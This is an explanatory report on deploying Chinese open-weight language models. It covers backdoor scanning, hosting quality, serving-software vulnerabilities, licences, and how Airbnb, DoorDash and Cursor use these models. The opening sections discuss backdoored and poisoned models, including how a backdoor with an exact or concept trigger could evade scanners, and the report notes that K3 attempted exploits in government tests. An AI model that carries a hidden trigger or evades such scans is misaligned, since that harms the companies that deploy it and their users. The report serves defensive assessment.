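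The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than a hundred times as many as the largest. The researchers had planted nearly all the backdoors themselves, by fine-tuning. A government or company trying to hide a backdoor would probably know about the scanner and could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the fuzziness. Bullwinkel and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they did not test triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model.

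The scanner would also miss the effect that CrowdStrike reported. It counts a candidate as a trigger for insecure code only if the rate of vulnerable programs at least doubles, and the words about Tibet raised R1's rate by 43%.

### Triggers with a meaning

A backdoor's trigger can be an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a book's title, was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers' own method ranked it second of the 512, between two strings of meaningless numbers, so an investigator would have had trouble recognising it as a clue.

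Qin, Hua and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find the idea that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple models but failed on more realistic ones. A backdoor triggered by an idea is the more relevant kind for a host worried that a model will behave differently when it works for a particular government, and there is no dependable way to find one.

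Other work has made progress on triggers that are fixed phrases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights of two small models, without running them. The method did less well on models trained to evade it. All eight still contained traces of the trigger, but the method's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first.

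*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and turning off certain features could stop the backdoor. But the researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the method is more useful for studying a backdoor than for finding one.

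Much of the field's evidence comes from similar artificial cases. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes experiments on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The backdoors in the programme's own models used random sentences as triggers and produced fixed sentences in response. High detection rates on such models are encouraging, but they do not show that the same methods would catch a carefully designed backdoor in a model with a trillion weights.

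### What a certificate could prove

A clean scan is still useful evidence against simple backdoors. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner finds 88% of these, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. It does not change the chance of a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect.

This is why Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that no certificate can guarantee the absence of a backdoor, even in a medium-sized model, and that new poisoning methods will always be ahead of the reviews. He still favours a standard test because it would make poisoning more expensive and deter less capable attackers.

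The argument applies equally to closed models. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot inspect the weights, and Microsoft notes that its scanner does not work on models available only through an API. Anyone can examine a Chinese open-weight model, and a single researcher who found a backdoor could warn every host. If lack of proof were enough reason to reject a model, companies would have to reject every model.

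However, a closed developer can search its own training data and run its own scans, and an American customer can sue an American company. China's intelligence services could also pressure a Chinese developer, and an American defence contractor is a more obvious target for them than an airline. It makes sense for the contractor to demand more evidence about a Chinese model than about an American one, even though neither can be proved safe.

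For most companies, checking the code is more practical than trying to prove that the model is clean. Booz Allen reports that standard scanners and code review missed many of the flaws it found, but security testing, where testers try to break into the running program, caught them. An airline should test its booking system this way whoever wrote the code, since programmers and American models also make mistakes. It could also have another developer's model review the code, because two unrelated models are unlikely to share a backdoor unless both learned it from the same poisoned web pages.

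## Kimi models on outside servers: what the host controls and must secure

In November 2025 Moonshot tested how well other companies ran its Kimi K2 models and found large differences, even though all of them were supposed to be running the same weights. On one model, several hosts produced a valid tool call every time, while others failed more than a quarter of the time. An airline that rents a Kimi model is also choosing the host's software and settings. The airline and the host must between them secure the system and supply any safeguards that aren't in the weights.

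### Moonshot's test of outside hosts

A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which a model specifies an action for the surrounding software to take. For example, an airline's AI agent might call a booking search tool with a reference number and a surname. A schema lists the fields each tool requires and the type of value each field takes. If a call doesn't match the schema, the software usually can't carry it out.

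For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own API. Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that match the schema. The F1 score measures how far the host's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's copy:

F1 = 2 × requests on which both call a tool / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

The table gives schema accuracy for some of the hosts. It also includes vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, which Moonshot tested in the same way.

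| Who or what ran the model | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |

A host could do well with one model and badly with another. DeepInfra made no errors on K2 0905 but got about one call in eight wrong on K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud did worse on K2 0905 than on K2 Thinking.

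The F1 scores showed faults that schema accuracy did not. Groq's calls on K2 0905 were all valid, but its F1 score was only 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% on the same model. It made 644 calls and Moonshot made 1,274. The F1 formula implies that both called a tool on about 485 of the same requests, so Nebius made no call on 62% of the requests where Moonshot did. On K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool on 91% of requests, nearly twice as often as Moonshot.

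Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, and the F1 score is calculated by treating the output of Moonshot's own service as correct. Models choose tokens partly at random, so when Moonshot compared repeated runs of K2 Thinking on its own API, the average F1 was only 76%. The company therefore accepted any score above 73%. Schema accuracy doesn't depend on Moonshot's judgement, and hosts can check their results because the company published the test program and half of the requests.

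These errors matter most for agents. If an agent needs ten tool calls to rebook a passenger, and each call independently has an 85% chance of being valid, all ten will be valid only about 20% of the time. If the airline's software checks each call against the schema and retries each invalid call once, that figure rises to about 80%.

### Why the same weights give different results

Quantisation is an obvious possible cause of worse output, because a host can save memory by storing the weights less precisely. Short tests may not reveal the damage, so Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a broader test called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, recommends using difficult mathematics problems with answers of up to 98,304 tokens.

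This problem is less likely with Kimi K3. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company trained the model with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, so a host that serves it at 4 bits is using the intended precision. Hosts can still convert the weights to another 4-bit format, or compress the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process earlier text again. A host that does either should repeat its safety tests as well as its capability tests, because quantisation brought back the refusals that Perplexity had trained out of R1.

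vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the best-documented failure, in which K2 0905 made only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's API. The main fault was in the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one stream of text and inserts markers to show who is speaking. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template code explicitly named, and the setting that adds this marker wasn't named.

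A second template fault appeared when an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, and the template inserted the list's code into the prompt as text. Moonshot corrected both faults in the files it publishes with the model. Hosts that had downloaded the model earlier needed the new template, even though the weights hadn't changed.

Sampling settings control how the software chooses a token. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

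pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the software picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.6. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%.

Users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi models, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. These settings are easy to get wrong because the right values differ between models. Moonshot tested K2 0905 at a temperature of 0.6 and K2 Thinking at 1.0. For K3, it used a top-p of 0.95 on single questions and 1.0 on agentic tasks.

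A host also decides how much text the model can read and write. K3 accepts about a million tokens, but a long conversation takes up memory that could serve other customers, so a host may set a lower limit. A low output limit can cut K3 off before it answers, because it always reasons first. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that include its earlier reasoning, and customers have to send that reasoning back with each new message. Dropping it saves tokens but gives the model a kind of conversation it wasn't trained on. Settings like these helped make GLM-5.3 look almost harmless in Japan's first test.

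The last step is parsing, in which the software finds the tool call in the model's output. Kimi's format puts the word "functions" before a tool's name. If an earlier message lacked that word, K2 sometimes copied the mistake, and vLLM discarded the call. Moonshot's API avoids this by correcting old messages before passing them to the model.

After the template fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 (76%). In some of the remaining errors, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot prevents this with a program it calls the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. Moonshot's 100% is therefore partly due to its software, not just the weights. Five other entries in Moonshot's K2 0905 results had a schema accuracy between 72% and 74%, close to vLLM's, which suggests they also lacked an Enforcer.

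### Checking a host of Kimi K3

The Kimi Vendor Verifier's six checks cover sampling settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and software engineering. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Moonshot has published all but the software engineering test, so a host's customer can repeat most of the checks.

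DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, failed 30 checks when it first ran the verifier on K3. A missing feature caused 26 of the failures. K3 lets customers add tools in the middle of a conversation, but DigitalOcean's software passed these additions along without processing them. The model could not have used the new tools, and customers would have received no error message. DigitalOcean added the feature and later passed Moonshot's tests.

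DigitalOcean could have raised its tool-call score by forcing K3 to call a tool every time, because every request in the test needed one. It chose not to, since real customers would have received unnecessary tool calls. Another host might force the calls anyway, so an airline should also test a host on the airline's own conversations, including some that need no tool.

Some errors will occur even on a correctly configured host. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model, warns that K3 occasionally writes tool calls that don't match the format its own parser requires, and recommends validating and retrying them. The guide also describes two settings for AMD processors that can conflict and corrupt the output without raising an error.

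CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 carefully for its July evaluation. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores with the model's weights quantised to 8 bits (FP8). It also followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, top-p, context length, output length, system prompt and reasoning effort, and preserved the model's reasoning between steps. A host that wants to run agents should add a tool-call test.

An airline that rents a model can ask its host which revision of the files it runs, what precision, limits and settings it uses, and how the hosted model's scores compare with the developer's. If the host can't answer, it probably hasn't checked these details itself.

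### The memory that Kimi K3 needs

K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits each, half the 2.8 terabytes they would need at 8 bits.

Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference probably comes from the scaling factors that the 4-bit format stores alongside the weights, and from parts of the model that use higher precision.

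K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. It has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them per token. The next token may require different experts, so the host has to keep all 896 in fast memory.

DigitalOcean runs K3 on servers with eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes. The 4-bit version fits on one server and leaves about 0.74 terabytes for the key-value cache and the calculations, but an 8-bit version wouldn't fit. DigitalOcean notes that each server can still handle relatively few users at once. vLLM's guide gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors as the minimum and recommends several servers for production traffic.

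An airline whose chatbot is busy in the morning and quiet at night would leave such machines idle for hours, while an outside host can share them among many customers. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes another option, in which Microsoft's cloud customers rent a copy managed by Fireworks. These customers should find out which of the two companies can read and store their prompts.

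The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights as K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it needs about as much memory at the same precision. GLM-5.2 is more practical for a company with its own servers. According to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), it has 753 billion weights, which take up about 0.75 terabytes at 8 bits, half as much as K3's at 4 bits.

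### Model files that can run code

Some weight files can carry malicious code. Files ending in ".bin" often use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

K3's weights use the safetensors format, but Moonshot AI also supplies Python code with them. Its instructions include turning on the "trust_remote_code" option, which lets this code run on the host's machine. A host should read the code before turning the option on, and then keep using the exact revision it read, because Moonshot, or someone who broke into its account, could change the code later.

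Even with the option off, vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 could run code from a model's files at start-up, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807*. Version 0.14.1 still overrode the host's setting for two models, Kimi K2.5 and Nvidia's NemotronVL. The security company Rapid7 describes this as an incomplete fix of two earlier flaws, one of them from 2025. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists another way for a malicious model to run code on vLLM before version 0.22.0, but only when the host uses Python's optimised mode.

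The chat template is also a program, so it can carry an attack. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* describes how SGLang before version 0.5.11 ran a model's template without isolating it from the rest of the server. A host that downloaded weights in the safe format could still have been attacked through the template.

### Attacks on the serving software

Attackers can exploit other flaws through ordinary requests. Suppose the airline's chatbot accepts photographs of damaged bags. In vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, an invalid image produced an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. NVD estimates that this reduced the number of guesses needed to work out the memory layout from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leak with a flaw in an image decoder to run code on the server.

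SGLang had several flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. CERT/CC, a security centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, found that a backup system for models with many experts accepted pickle files from anyone who could reach it. CERT/CC also reported that SGLang could reveal its access keys in one configuration and let outsiders copy the model's weights in another. Theft of the weights matters mainly if the airline has fine-tuned the model on private records, since anyone can download the original weights.

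Updating the software promptly fixes many of these problems, but a patch isn't always available. When CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), there was no patch and SGLang's maintainers had not replied. A host therefore needs to keep the serving software off the public internet, behind a gateway that checks each request's sender and contents.

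Few of these risks come from the model being Chinese. The image flaw and the open network connections could equally affect an American model on the same software. Even the flaw linked by name to Kimi K2.5 was in vLLM's own files and also affected an Nvidia model. The developer's nationality matters more for the code and template that come with the weights, because a host has to trust whoever wrote them. However, the code and template are short enough for a programmer to read, unlike the weights.

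To detect damaged or altered files, the host can compare each downloaded file's cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A match means the file is almost certainly the one the developer released, but it doesn't show that the original was safe. The host should also store its own copy so that a restarted server doesn't fetch a newer revision nobody has tested.

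Blocking outbound connections limits the damage if malicious code reaches the server. A model server must receive prompts and return answers, but once the model files are installed, it rarely needs to contact the wider internet. The model's tools need some outside access, so the host can run them on separate machines and allow each tool to reach only the addresses it uses.

The tools should also have narrow permissions. The airline's software can check who the passenger is and then let the agent open only that passenger's bookings. A hijacked agent then could not read anyone else's. The software could also require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount. It must apply the same rules to tools that a customer adds to K3 mid-conversation, because an attacker might get around a check that runs only at the start.

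### Safeguards the host has to supply

K3 attempted exploits in the British and American tests despite its refusal training, so a host can't rely on that training alone. NVIDIA (2026), which also offers K3, makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy it.

An input filter checks a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. K3 returns its reasoning separately from the answer, so the output filter has to check both or the airline has to hide the reasoning. If the service displays text as the model generates it, a filter that waits for the complete answer will be too late. The airline can hold back each sentence until the filter has checked it, which adds a short delay.

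Logs let the airline investigate complaints. Each entry should record the model's revision, the template and the sampling settings, since any of them could explain a bad answer. It should also record every tool call and its result. The prompts may contain passport numbers, so the airline needs to remove such details, restrict who can read the logs and delete them on a schedule.

Abuse monitoring is meant to catch patterns across messages, which a filter that checks one message at a time would miss. For example, someone who tries 500 booking references in an hour probably isn't a passenger, even though any one of those requests would probably look like a passenger's. An outside host may be able to tell only that the requests came from the airline. The airline knows which passenger's account sent each one, so it has to do at least part of the monitoring itself.

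A host that never updated its K2 files would still have the faulty template, but installing every change automatically could put an untested model in front of passengers. The host can try each update on a second copy, rerun its tests and then move customers over. It should install security fixes to the serving software without waiting for the next planned model change.

The host also needs a way to withdraw the model, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy on someone else's servers. This requires keeping a tested replacement ready, either the previous version or a different model. When the airline withdraws an agent, it should also cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and check for bookings the agent left half-changed.

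### The Kimi K3 licence and the MIT licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The Kimi K3 licence also lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but adds conditions for large businesses.

| | Kimi K3 licence | MIT licence (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model | Needs an agreement with Moonshot if the seller and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months | No extra condition |
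| Large commercial products | Must prominently display "Kimi K3" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | No extra condition |
| Use only inside the company | Exempt from both conditions above | No extra condition |
| Warranty | None | None |

The condition on selling access is new. Willison notes that the earlier K2 licence required only the display of the model's name. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. A large company that sells access to any language model also needs Moonshot's agreement before using K3 commercially in its own products.

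The airline wouldn't need such an agreement for its chatbot, because the licence excludes products that use the model only within particular features. But it might have to display the name, because a large airline's website easily takes in more than $20 million a month. The airline could argue that the chatbot is a separate product with no revenue of its own. It can avoid the question by using Moonshot's own service or one of its "certified inference partners", which the licence exempts from both conditions. A smaller or uncertified host may be cheaper, but the exemption wouldn't apply.

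The licence conditions also cover models derived from K3, so they still apply after fine-tuning. Converted versions can come with further terms, as Nvidia's 4-bit version does. Hosts' summaries of the terms can also be wrong. Nvidia's page for its hosted K3 lists a "Modified MIT License", which fitted K2 but not K3, so a company should read the licence in the files it downloads.

Neither the GLM-5.2 licence nor the K3 licence protects the user if someone claims that the model infringes their copyright. A large American host can offer GLM-5.2 without contacting Z.ai, but it needs a contract with Moonshot to offer K3, and a government could forbid it to sign or keep one.

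## Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor: how three companies use Chinese models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding program Cursor, have all used Chinese open-weight models. Much of what the public knows about how they do so comes from "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page investigative report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The committees warn that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese AI, as phone carriers once came to depend on Huawei's network equipment. The three cases support the committees' worry that a model's origin is easy to hide, but they give less reason to think that a company would struggle to replace a Chinese model.

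### The investigation

The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says investigators also reviewed internal evaluation records and received classified briefings.

The report comes from two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. The committees' senior Democrats received copies of the letter to Airbnb but did not sign it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in roughly the first 20 pages of the report, the part it covers, that any of the three companies had broken a law.

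The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three had already attracted attention. Airbnb's chief executive had praised a Chinese model to a journalist, a co-founder of DoorDash had done the same on social media, and an outside developer had exposed the origin of Cursor's model. The cases are therefore weak evidence about companies that use Chinese models without disclosing it.

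The chairmen became more sympathetic to the companies as the investigation went on. In April they told Airbnb that American adopters were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By the end of July they accepted that companies had practical reasons to choose these models, including lower costs, more customisation and less reliance on a few closed providers (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The same press release's claim that open-weight models lack guardrails is too broad, since GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions.

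### Airbnb: Qwen in customer support

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another, a fine-tuned model, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had explained the choice in October 2025 by calling Qwen "fast and cheap".

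The models process guests' and hosts' messages to the assistant, along with material from support staff's cases and calls. This data probably includes names, addresses and descriptions of disputes. But the models run on a service provider's servers in the United States, so Alibaba receives none of it unless the provider passes it on. The committees accept that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

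The chairmen's April letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, warned that Chinese models censor and slant their answers, that they are easy to misuse, and that a company using one through an API may expose its data to Chinese law. Airbnb's choice of an American host largely removes the third danger. The other two depend on the weights, and the letter's evidence for them comes mainly from tests of DeepSeek's models. The chairmen applied that evidence to Qwen on the grounds that Alibaba must follow the same content rules, which they said gave Qwen "identical structural vulnerabilities".

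That step in the argument is weak, because Chinese models that follow the same rules behave quite differently. CEIAS found that Qwen was much less prone than DeepSeek to political digressions in Mandarin, but Qwen did worst in Booz Allen's test of code. Neither result applies directly to Airbnb's versions, because Airbnb has customised them.

In their letter, the chairmen asked Airbnb whether it had carried out an independent security evaluation of the weights before deployment and whether anyone had audited them for backdoors. If nobody had, they asked whether the company had discussed that decision. News accounts of the report do not include Airbnb's answers. A thorough audit could have measured refusals, political slant and errors in the summaries, though it could not have ruled out a well-hidden backdoor. Errors in summaries deserve particular attention because a guest may notice a bad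 answer from an assistant but may never see the case summary given to an employee. If one summary in a thousand left out an important fact, Airbnb's staff would receive 250 faulty summaries a day.

### DoorDash: many models, most of them easy to replace

DoorDash came to the committees' attention on 6 July 2026, when its co-founder Andy Fang described the company's AI code reviewer on social media. The reviewer sends difficult tasks to an American frontier model and lower-level ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. According to Fortune (2026), Fang wrote that this gave "better quality [at] cheaper cost".

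ComplexDiscovery reports that the committees asked DoorDash to list every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025, including in development and testing. According to IANS, DoorDash replied that its staff had tried, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese companies. It said it had approved 25 Chinese model families and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each.

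This threshold is hard to interpret because $5,000 could pay for a huge amount of text or for a short experiment on expensive rented servers. At Z.ai's API price for GLM-5.2, it buys about 1.1 billion tokens of output, or some 850 million words, and it could buy even more from a small model, which costs less to run. The 25 families together cost at least $125,000, which is very little for a company of DoorDash's size, but the true total may be far higher.

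Like Airbnb, DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. It presumably ran the models itself or through outside hosts, since using a Chinese developer's paid API would have involved both payment and an agreement. The code reviewer processes DoorDash's source code. Public accounts of the report do not list what data the other models process.

DoorDash did compare models on quality and cost. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the company's AI laboratory found both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. As Quartz describes it, the laboratory's post did not cover security. A spokesperson said DoorDash looked forward to discussing with the committees how it uses AI "safely and responsibly", including American frontier models and open-weight ones.

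DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The difference is plausible, because a code reviewer that already divides its work between two models can send all of it to one by changing a setting. A company that has built prompts, tools and tests around one model's behavior has to adjust and retest all of them for a new model.

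### Cursor: a Chinese base under an American name

In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model available inside Cursor. Anysphere built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention this in the launch announcement.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later described how Cursor chose a base model and trained it. The three candidates it names are all Chinese, and Cursor compared them on three private tests.

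| Base model | Coding questions answered correctly | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Difficulty predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

The coding questions covered facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. In the editing test, a model had to reproduce a file after a long series of changes, and the score is the average distance, in characters, from the correct version. The last column measures how well a model predicts Anysphere's private code, which it cannot have seen in training. For each token tᵢ, the team took the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and added up the negative logarithms:

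total = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. A low total therefore means the model predicted the code well.

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, but Anysphere chose Kimi because it performed well in general and ran efficiently on the company's systems. All three tests measured coding ability, and none included a check for backdoors or for whether political words made the model's code less secure. Those checks would have been sensible for a coding model that works on other companies' software.

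Anysphere then trained Kimi further in two phases. It first continued pretraining on a large mix of data, most of it code, to teach the model more about programming. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training favoured the behaviour that produced good solutions. VentureBeat reported that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

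The extra training raised the score on CursorBench, a test that Anysphere built from its engineers' coding sessions, from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. That put Composer 2 between Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and GPT-5.4 (63.9%). The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, where Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Anysphere measured Kimi at 65.1%. Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi with its own set-up, which would leave almost no gain. Composer 2 evidently improved most on the kind of work that Anysphere had trained it for.

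Composer 2 handles more sensitive material than a customer-service chatbot usually does, because it reads and edits a customer's files, searches the whole codebase and runs commands. According to Senator Cotton's office, large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software. Using a base model from Beijing does not in itself send their code there. Moonshot said in a statement that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot did not mention a price or whether it received any of what Cursor paid.

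### How the name disappeared and how outsiders recovered it

A developer called Fynn identified the base model within hours of the launch. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes through. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part stands for Kimi K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

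Robinson confirmed the finding the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a miss not to mention Kimi in the original post. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, published later on Cursor's website, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and thanked the team behind it.

Composer 2 shows how easily a model's origin gets lost. Kimi K2.5 came with a name, a licence and a page describing it. Anysphere changed the weights, renamed the model Composer 2 and kept the new weights private. Customers send in code and get code back, and nothing in the exchange identifies Moonshot. Suppose the airline from the earlier examples bans Chinese models but lets its programmers use Cursor. In March, those programmers could have written part of the booking system with a model derived from Kimi without knowingly breaking the ban.

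Outsiders can look for a hidden base model in several ways, but most of the evidence they can get is incomplete.

- **Names in network traffic or files.** These can be nearly conclusive, as in Cursor's case, but a company can easily change or hide them.
- **The tokenizer**, the component that divides text into tokens. A developer who trains an existing model further normally keeps its tokenizer, because the weights depend on it. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2 and found its tokenizer identical to Kimi's. A match is only a clue, because a developer can also use an existing tokenizer for a model with entirely new weights.
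- **The weights themselves.** Models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, while a further-trained model usually stays close to its base. Someone with both sets of files could therefore see the relationship, but outsiders do not have Composer 2's files.
- **Behaviour**, such as unusual phrases, mistakes or refusals. This can mislead, because a model can pick up habits from another model's outputs.

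DeepSeek's version of Llama shows the problem with using behaviour to identify a model's origin. Its refusals on Chinese politics would have pointed to DeepSeek, which supplied the later training, but Meta trained the base. A useful record of a model's origin has to include who trained the base and who did the later training.

National labels can mislead for the same reason. US agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had trained their models on large quantities of output from American models. The committees also cite a Forbes report that American firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. A product like Composer 2 may therefore combine an American company's training with a Chinese base model that was trained on American data and the output of American models.

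### What an AI bill of materials would list

The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers identify the models inside a product and trace their origins. Some software companies already give their customers similar lists of components. Public information is enough to fill in much of an AI bill of materials for Composer 2.

| Item | Entry for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Base model and developer | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI |
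| Licence of the base model | A modified MIT licence |
| Later training | By Anysphere: continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks |
| Data for the later training | A large mix, mostly code |
| Data for the base model | Moonshot would have to supply this |
| Host | Fireworks |
| Tests before deployment | Coding ability, following instructions, code quality |

A complete list would also give the exact revision of the base model's files and their cryptographic hash, because developers sometimes change files without changing a model's name. The seller would have to update the list with each new version. In their April letter, the chairmen effectively asked Airbnb for a rough bill of materials covering each model's name, version, developer and purpose, how Airbnb accessed it, and what the company knew about its training data.

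A list like this helps a buyer decide what to test. If an airline learned that its coding assistant was built on Kimi, it could repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on the assistant or look up problems other testers had found in that base. But the list cannot show that a model is safe, and its accuracy depends on the seller's honesty. Anysphere knew which base it had used and left it out of the announcement. A buyer that cares about a model's origin could ask for the list in its contract, so that a false entry has consequences.

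Anysphere was more open when it released Composer 2.5, announcing that the new model used the same Kimi K2.5 base. Cursor's share of the computing had risen to 85%, according to The Decoder, but this figure does not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Further training on code could leave a political refusal or a backdoor in place because the new tasks would not train it away.

### How widely American companies use these models

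Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models would not appear in the developers' revenue. Estimates of how common such use is have to rely on indirect figures, each of which has a serious weakness.

| Figure | Source | What it leaves out or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models | House report, according to Bot Mutiny | Downloads are not deployments |
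| Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026 | Fortune | Only one service, for one week |
| Developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026 | Luong | Many may have no users, and private products are missing |
| Nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models | Senator Cotton's office | A second-hand estimate from one report |

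Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. An automatic test that downloads a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, even if nobody uses the model for anything else. A large company can add just one download, then copy the model to a thousand servers. The 41% covers only downloads of open models, so it doesn't show how Chinese models compare with closed ones such as Claude or GPT.

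The OpenRouter figure measures actual use, which makes it better evidence. But OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, often to save money. The figure also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies like Airbnb that arrange their own hosting.

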